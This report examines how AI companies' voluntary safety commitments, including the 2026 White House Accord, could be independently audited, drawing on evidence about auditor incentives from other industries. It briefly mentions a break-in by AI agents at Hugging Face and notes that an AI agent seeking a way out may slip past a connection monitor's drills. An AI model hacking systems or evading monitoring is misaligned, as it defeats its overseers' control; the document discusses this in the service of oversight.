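# Independent verification of companies' voluntary safety commitments

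## What have AI companies promised, and what would it take to verify it?

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that a company has no legal duty to make. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have made many such promises, some jointly at the invitation of governments and others alone as company policy. The promises cover matters such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, securing the files that contain a trained model, and withholding a model that proves too risky. For most of this period, only the company that made a promise could know whether it had kept it.

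Third-party verification means that someone other than the company or its customer checks whether a claim or promise holds. Outsiders have long done this for financial accounts, consumer products and food supply chains. On 29 September 2026, six large US technology companies signed a White House agreement that includes an outside check for AI. The value of that check depends on details the companies had mostly not settled when they signed.

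### The promises, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The companies promised to test their models for faults by attacking them, both internally and with outside help (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to reward people who report weaknesses. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

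*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records an early change in the scope of these commitments. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company whose new models did not surpass that level had no obligations under it. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Neither version included a monitoring mechanism.

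Companies made the next round of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, they promised to write policies that set out how they assess risk and at what thresholds they will act to reduce it. Anyone can check whether a company has written such a policy, but the promise's value depends on what the company chooses to put in it.

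Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a news report from May 2025, describes how the policy works: Anthropic tests a new model for abilities such as copying itself to other computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results determine the model's risk level, which Anthropic labels ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on, for AI Safety Level. Anthropic promises to withhold the model until it has safeguards to match that level, and it judges for itself whether it has complied.

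The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, is a single page. President Trump signed it, and so did one leading executive from each of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). A run of security incidents came before it, above all a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. Each company commits to four layers:

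1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the aims its makers intend) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company repairs any faults.
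3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and makes sure that repairs happen.

In the third layer, an auditor tests whether the company's controls work "as intended". Without a common standard, this means as the company intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that every control works even if the controls are modest.

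The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and they acknowledged that it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law. Until then the Accord has no legal force. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody had announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball (2026) in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). None of the four layers lets one company see what another is doing, so the companies could police each other only at the regular meetings.

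The White House gave dates for these commitments on 3 December 2026, after the signatories met with the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* carries the statement. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Oddly, they are to hire the auditor a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. The statement also does not make clear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each have its own.

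### Inspection, audit and evaluation

People in this field use the word "audit" loosely, which affects how much assurance a clean result gives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definitions. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is broader and covers any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which ends in some degree of assurance that the organisation has told the truth or meets a standard. Inspection is an older word for an outsider going to look in person. This report uses "inspector" for the outside person or body that does the checking in any industry, and "evaluator" for an outside organisation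 that tests AI models or reviews an AI company's safety practices.

Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon. In a model evaluation, testers ask the chatbot dangerous questions and measure how much it helps. Inspectors visit the company and check whether the filter that blocks such questions is running on live traffic. Auditors check whether the company ran the filter all year, who could switch it off, whether staff logged the exceptions, and whether the published account matches the logs. The chatbot can pass the evaluation while the company fails the audit, for instance because the version tested differs from the version customers use.

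Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and examines more of the organisation. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet.

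The Accord describes the external auditor as "independent", a word accountants use in two senses. Independence in fact is freedom from influence on the findings. Independence in appearance is the absence of ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt that freedom. An honest inspector who earns half her income from the firm she inspects may well have the first kind but lacks the second. Outsiders can see an inspector's ties but not her judgement, so most safeguards address independence in appearance. Brundage and colleagues list several, including mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and company. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research. Their employers stand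 to gain from a larger market for audits, a tie readers ought to know about, though the proposals may still be right.

### Six choices that every scheme makes

Anyone who designs an inspection scheme settles six questions, deliberately or by default: who sets the standard, who chooses the inspector, who pays, what the inspector may see, who publishes the findings, and what happens if the inspected party fails. The two White House agreements compare as follows.

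| Choice | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Nobody defined what counts as fulfilment | The companies, at regular meetings; minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 |
| Who picks the inspector | No inspector | Each company |
| Who pays | No inspector | Not stated; each company hires its own auditor |
| What the inspector may see | No inspector | Not stated |
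| Who publishes | Each company reports on itself | Nobody has a duty to publish the audit |
| What follows from failure | No penalty | The board committee sees to repairs; no penalty |

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments, which named no inspector, but it still leaves most details of verification to the company or unspecified. According to a National Law Review commentary, it sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or reporting requirements, and gives the government no role in selecting or approving auditors. The public may end up relying on the companies' own word that they passed their audits.

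The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports letting companies choose auditors who need no government licence. It argues that licensing regimes have well-known faults and that the technology changes too fast for a detailed rulebook to keep up. On this view, a specialist auditor still scrutinises the company's claims, and if something goes wrong, the courts can later tell a reckless company from an unlucky one. But even Cato asks who decides whether internal controls are "robust". Someone has to set that standard, and the need is more pressing when companies choose their own auditors, because auditors with no fixed standard can compete for clients by being less demanding.

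Commercial auditors have noticed the problem themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), asked for rules for people like himself, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both have a commercial interest, since Desai runs a firm that offers this kind of assurance and entry rules tend to favor firms that already meet them. Still, their requests for limits are significant because they would profit from an unregulated rush of audit contracts.

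The most important unspecified detail may be what the inspector is allowed to see. The word "auditor" can describe anything from someone who reads documents the company has selected to an embedded evaluator whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems.

### From a vague promise to a testable claim

Before an inspector can check a promise, someone has to rewrite it so that evidence could show it to be false. For example, under a clause in Anthropic's framework as it stood in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the policy) propose changes and the board of directors approves them, "in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust". The Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable, can appoint some of the directors. A company spokesperson quoted the clause to Obsolete as proof that the company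 could not alter its policy at will.

The clause sounds firm, and parts of it are. But "consultation" could mean a month of written exchange or a phone call after the vote, and "changes" might or might not include a deleted footnote. A testable version could run like this:

- For every alteration to the policy's wording that took effect in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer signed a written proposal.
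- Each trustee received the full new text, with the changes marked, at least fourteen days before the board voted.
- The trustees' written response reached every director before the vote.
- The text that the company published is the text that the board approved.

The policy does not mention fourteen days. In practice, setting the standard means choosing that number, and a company that chooses it alone can choose two days instead.

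An inspector would need only a few records: the signed proposals, the emails or document-sharing logs that show when each trustee received the draft, the trustees' replies, the board's minutes with their attachments, and the history of the published page. Logs matter more than minutes because someone can write minutes afterwards. The inspector would interview the trustees first, one at a time and without company staff in the room, and ask concrete questions, such as when they first saw the draft, what they objected to, and whether anything changed as a result. The inspector could also interview the secretary who circulated the papers, who may know more than the chief executive.

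The inspector should then test the claim by starting from the published versions. This means comparing each version with the previous one word by word, listing every difference, and tracing each back to a proposal, a consultation and a vote. Starting from the company's own list of approved changes would miss any changes that skipped the process. A single difference that can't be traced refutes the claim. If every difference can be traced and the trustees' recollections match the logs, the claim holds for that year, though the test doesn't assess whether the changes were wise.

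A promise about a technical control needs a different kind of test. For example, a company might turn the Accord's line about models that access systems in unintended ways into a claim that monitoring software flags any connection from a training environment to an address outside an approved list, and that a member of staff responds within an hour. It would be better for the inspector to trigger harmless forbidden connections at unannounced times and count the alarms, because reading the monitoring policy proves little.

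It takes many such drills to show that the monitor rarely misses a connection. If the chance of a miss is *p*, the chance of a clean record over *n* independent drills is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The inspector can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* for which that figure falls below 0.05. Twenty clean drills rule out only miss rates above about 14%, and it takes around sixty to rule out rates above 5%. In general, *n* clean drills rule out miss rates above roughly 3/*n*. These limits apply only to the kinds of connection the inspector thought to try, and an AI agent looking for a way out may find another kind.

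Promises are much easier to check when they include dates and numbers. TIME had reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation papers, that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024. This allowed Obsolete to question the Trust's record without inside access. In May 2025, Anthropic's website listed four directors in all. That number doesn't establish how many of them the Trust had appointed, but it gave a reporter a precise question to ask the company, which had not answered by the time of publication.

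### What outsiders can establish from public documents

Wang and colleagues have made the most comprehensive attempt to check AI companies' promises from the outside. They split the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text, and scored all sixteen signatories on them. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analyses. A company earned a point only if a public document showed that it had done what the indicator described. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, the team gathered documents by hand and with an automated search, and two authors scored the pair independently. The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

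OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.3%. The average was 53.3% according to the body of the paper and 54% according to its abstract. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

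Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, and only the lower one can be right. The commitment has three indicators and no company met all of them, so the five companies that scored above zero could have earned at most ten of the 48 points available to all sixteen, or 20.8%.

A zero in this exercise means that the team found no public evidence, not that the company broke its word. Wang and colleagues make clear that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof. A firm may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, several of them because they make no models that produce either. Meta's partnerships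 with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The vaguest promises, such as to "advance privacy", were almost impossible to score because it is unclear what would count as breaking them.

The newest comparable grading is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Unlike the study by Wang and colleagues, the index rates how good a company's safety practices are, whether or not the company promised them. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, they used public data and information from the companies, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not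 answer the institute's survey.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports low overall scores for every company. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic received 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B−. For "existential safety", which concerns the control of AI at or beyond human level, six of the nine companies failed and the best two got a D+. These grades depend far more on reviewers' judgement than yes-or-no indicators do, and a company's low grade may reflect its failure to answer a survey as much as its conduct.

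A third exercise, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered only the frameworks. The researchers used more than 100 pages of company documents and took them at face value. They warn that this can underrate a company that has good practices but documents little of what it does, and overrate one that makes detailed promises but follows through poorly. They cite xAI as an example of poor follow-through, because it committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them.

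The xAI case shows fairly well what outsiders can learn from public documents. They can tell that a company has broken a promise to publish something, because the publication is missing, or that a promise is too vague to test. They can hardly ever confirm a promise about what happens inside the company, such as who has access to the weights, whether a safety team had time to finish its work, or whether someone softened a bad result before release. Brundage and colleagues add that when companies do let outsiders in, it is under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

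### Promises that change before anyone checks them

An inspector also needs a commitment to stay unchanged long enough to check it. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete pointed out that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards, with no need to define the next one in advance. The company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original commitment also included "warning sign evaluations", tests that show a model is getting close. An inspector would therefore have had a problem to report under the 2023 policy but not under the 2025 one. The change appeared in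 a marked-up document on Anthropic's website, but not in the main list of revisions.

A larger change came with version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's policy page describes a comprehensive rewrite built on two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Earlier versions had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for such an exception is that if one company pauses alone, rivals will overtake it, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the world will be no safer.

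That argument has some merit. A promise that a company would be certain to break under pressure protects nobody, and rewriting it openly is more honest than keeping it on the website and ignoring it. But the rewrite also made the promise harder to verify. Under the old pledge, an inspector had to establish how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were adequate, and the evidence for both was inside Anthropic. The new condition depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, and therefore on what OpenAI and Google have developed but not released. An inspector hired by Anthropic has no right to examine that work. Only a body with access to several companies could determine whether the condition holds.

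According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Companies will keep revising their frameworks, and often they should, because the technology changes and first drafts contain mistakes. An inspection scheme can handle these revisions if the inspector keeps a dated copy of every version, judges a company's conduct by the version in force at the time, and reports each weakened promise alongside the findings. The Accord has no rule requiring these steps.

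## How do an inspector's findings change when the inspected firm chooses and pays?

Each company that signed the White House Accord will hire its own auditor. Many other industries also use this auditee-pays model, in which the inspected firm chooses and pays its inspector, so the inspector has a reason to please the firm whose faults she is supposed to find. Researchers have studied how this affects findings in pollution audits, car exhaust tests, bond ratings and factory inspections. The strongest evidence comes from an Indian state where researchers changed the rules for a random half of the factories and then checked the inspectors' readings against independent ones.

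### A simple model of the inspector's choice

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An inspector has found a fault and must decide whether to report it. If she reports it, she loses the client with probability *p*, and the client's future business is worth *V*, so honesty costs her *pV* on average. If she hides the fault, someone catches her with probability *q*, and she then pays *D* in fines and lost business. Hiding therefore costs her *qD* on average. An inspector who cares only about money hides the fault when

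*pV* > *qD*

Suppose a client is worth $1 million to an inspector, and she has a 50% chance of losing the client if she reports a fault. If she hides it, she has a 5% chance of being caught, which would cost her $4 million. The expected cost is $500,000 for reporting the fault and $200,000 for hiding it, so she hides it.

A regulator could change this result by assigning inspectors to firms at random. The firm could then no longer dismiss an inspector it dislikes, so *p* would fall to 0 and honesty would cost her nothing. Even a small chance of being caught would make it better for her to report the fault. Alternatively, the regulator could leave the choice of inspector with the firm but pay for someone else to re-inspect the site. If this raises *q* to 0.2, hiding the fault costs her $800,000, more than the $500,000 that honesty costs, so she reports it. With these numbers, reporting is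 the better choice for her once *q* passes 0.125.

Threatening a larger penalty *D* costs nothing, but it deters an inspector only up to the amount she can pay. If her firm is worth only $1 million, a $4 million penalty deters her no more than a $1 million one, and *q* would have to exceed 0.5 to keep her honest.

The model leaves out a lot. A firm that can't dismiss its inspector may still be able to bribe her. An inspector can avoid finding faults by not looking for them, which also saves her money. Many inspectors would report a fault at a loss because they think it is right. But the model predicts that findings get harsher when *p* falls or *q* rises, which researchers can test.

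### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, a state in western India, has had third-party environmental audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections were failing. Factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollutants, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reform of this system over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

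The old system required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. These safeguards did not prevent false reporting. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements and making up the readings.

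The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these private audits. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
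3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-inspected a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the rate, but the visits were unannounced. The median re-inspection came ten days after the audit.
4. From the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-inspections got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

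At the end of the second year, the team also re-inspected a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand, to check how accurate that system was. The table compares the two systems at that point. The first three rows are approximate because they combine several of the study's regression estimates. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
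|---|---|---|
| All readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the legal limit, according to re-inspections | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |
| Airborne dust just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne dust just under the limit, according to re-inspections | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the dust limit, most of them only just, while re-inspections found 59% over it. A reading slightly under the limit attracts less attention than a very low one, and an auditor can write it down without visiting the chimney. Auditors still reported false readings just under the limit after the reform, but less often.

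The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the reform changed who hired them and who might check their work, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors. Fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year, and nine had done so in the first. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system.

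About six months after the last audit, a separate survey measured the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed a plant's conduct where a bad result led to a serious penalty. The Accord has no penalty for failing an audit, so an honest auditor might achieve less there.

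The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on several plants under the old system that had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, since those plants had long records of violations. The effect on auditors' honesty is much larger and doesn't depend on those plants.

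The experiment can't fully show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant under the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test each separately. Two comparisons offer hints, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently had a plant re-inspected also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too. Other changes at the same time could explain part of either result.

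The researchers also give reasons to expect the parts of the package to depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can pocket the extra money. Re-inspection is less effective if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency keeps attracting clients. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements. In the model's terms, the package lowered *p* and raised *q* together, so the effect of either change alone is unknown.

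Duflo and colleagues estimate the gross cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. The trial lasted only two years, and re-inspectors might eventually start to collude with the auditors they check. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and some evidence suggests that especially dirty plants avoided being audited.

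It would be harder to do the same for AI companies. The Gujarat re-inspectors repeated the same measurement at the same pipe a few days later. Deciding whether a company monitors its models adequately takes judgement, and two honest auditors could disagree. Auditors also need time to learn how a complex organisation works, so the researchers suggest assigning them to such clients for longer than one year.

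### When the customer can go next door

Gujarat's plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. In theory, auditors with more rivals should be more tempted to be lenient, because unhappy clients can leave more easily. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) tested this using 28 million exhaust tests that 11,423 licensed stations in New York State carried out between 2007 and 2010.

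New York fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price. Most of them also repair cars, which is worth far more to them than the test. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost its owner over $2,200 a year, and about half of what a garage charges for such work is gross margin. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. A failed test can also bring in repair work, but the owner can take the car elsewhere for the repair and the second test. Stations also face penalties, but the state revoked 66 inspection licences and suspended 109 in 2010, which is few compared with the number of stations in the study.

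Each additional station within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points higher after Bennett and colleagues adjusted for mileage, model, age and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase corresponds to each extra competitor letting through about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor added the most, and the total effect kept growing up to about the sixth.

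This study is observational, and stations in dense areas may differ in other ways, but two comparisons make cheating the most likely explanation. First, some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or an electricity company. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other stations were nearby. Second, the researchers compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a problem by wiping the car's memory of past faults, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the car has finished checking itself. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 may take the test with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one, so the trick works better on older cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

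Stations in their first year responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones did. New stations have few loyal customers, and 40% closed within a year. This is a problem for the Cato Institute's case for letting companies choose freely among unlicensed auditors, because the Accord creates demand for a new kind of audit, and some of the firms that supply it may be new and have few clients. Competition can still improve audits in ways that both clients and the public value, such as speed or technical skill, but it becomes harmful when clients judge good service by whether they pass.

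### Changing who pays

A bond rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's stopped charging the investors who read its ratings and began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same switch in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*). In the four years between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

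*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors. After it began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. This suggests that S&P had not just become more optimistic about companies in general, which should have raised its ratings for all bonds.

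This result alone doesn't establish that the higher ratings were wrong, because S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) comes closer to testing accuracy. Mählmann found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for those firms' bonds.

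Raters also seem to earn more when they are generous. When Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their rating scales, their clients received better ratings. According to *Do Rating Agencies Benefit*, the two agencies then collected larger fees and gained market share. This is evidence that a rater's findings affect its future business, which in the model means that *pV* is well above zero.

Some researchers defend the arrangement. *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a report from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, concludes that ratings paid for by issuers give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the possible conflict of interest. It notes that even among the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, higher-rated bonds defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. This is useful evidence that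 the ratings contained information about relative risk, but it gives little indication of whether they were too high overall. A teacher who raises every mark by one grade still ranks the students correctly, but an employer who hires anyone with a B will hire some students who earned a C. Inspectors' findings often have the same problem if they are too generous, because what matters is whether a firm passes a threshold.

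A rater also doesn't necessarily become neutral when someone other than the rated firm pays. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, an unpublished draft, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors want high yields but must hold extra capital against poorly rated bonds, so a generous rating suits them too. The finding is preliminary, but it fits the model. What matters is whether the payer wants an accurate rating, and investors sometimes prefer a generous one.

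Large brands and retailers send auditors to their suppliers to check for problems such as unsafe conditions or excessive hours. Sometimes the brand pays and sometimes the supplier does, so the results can be compared directly. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when the audit team was less experienced, less trained or all male, or when it included someone who had visited that supplier before.

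*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), by the same researchers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that the result on payment supports the view that the audited organisation should not pay, and that the result on repeat visits supports rotating auditors. Auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, but those with higher educational credentials did not.

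The evidence for rotating auditors is weaker than the evidence that payment affects findings. An auditor who returns to a factory may find fewer faults because she has grown fond of the manager, or because the factory repaired the faults she found last time. Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could serve one plant, but its auditors still filed false reports, since the next auditor also needed clients. Rotation may reduce the effect of familiarity, but it doesn't change *p* if the firm picks the replacement. The effect of payment is easier to believe because it agrees with the results from Gujarat and from bond ratings, although suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ in other ways from those that don't.

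### Bias that the inspector doesn't notice

So far the inspector has known about the fault and chosen whether to report it, but psychologists have raised the possibility that she may never see it. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein, Don Moore and others, who suggest that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests.

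In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe an experiment in which participants estimated the value of a fictional company that was up for sale. Everyone read the same information, but some played the buyer's auditor and others the seller's. The sellers' auditors arrived at higher values. The researchers then asked for a private estimate and offered a reward for coming close to the valuation of impartial experts. Despite this incentive to be accurate, the sellers' auditors' private estimates were still about 30% higher on average than those of the buyers' auditors, so the participants appear to have believed their own biased figures.

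In a related experiment, professional auditors judged the same accounting more favourably when they imagined that the company had hired them than when they imagined working for an outside investor. Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman later published a fuller account in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). These role-plays used imaginary clients, so they don't measure how large the bias is in a real audit. A client who has paid the auditor for ten years might create a stronger bias, while professional standards and a second reviewer might weaken it.

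If the bias is unconscious, penalties for lying will do less than the model predicts, because an inspector who thinks she is telling the truth doesn't expect to be caught. Disclosing the conflict of interest won't correct her judgement either. Random assignment still helps because it weakens the inspector's tie to the firm. Re-inspection also helps, because a second inspector can catch an honest mistake as easily as a lie.

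The Gujarat results provide some evidence against the strongest version of this view. The same audit firms became far more accurate when their incentives changed, so much of the earlier misreporting was evidently deliberate. But a pollution reading leaves little room for interpretation. Unconscious bias probably matters more where the inspector has to weigh ambiguous evidence, such as when judging whether a dangerous capability is "adequately" safeguarded.

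### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, collapsed and killed 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, had hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, to certify the dam's stability. The subsidiary had certified the dam as stable four months before the collapse.

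According to state prosecutors, Vale had first engaged another engineering firm, Tractebel, for that review, but Tractebel declined to certify the dam in September 2018. It was concerned about liquefaction, in which wet, packed waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Vale then turned to TÜV SÜD, which certified the dam.

TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction. A safety factor is the strength of a structure divided by the load on it, so a value of 1 means the structure is about to fail. Experts Vale had consulted had recommended at least 1.3. In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer predicted that Vale would press the firm on whether it would sign even if the dam didn't pass.

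In January 2020, the prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide and alleged that the companies had colluded to hide the state of the dam. Both companies have contested the allegations. Some of the engineers may have sincerely thought that 1.09 was good enough, as one would expect from the experiments on unconscious bias.

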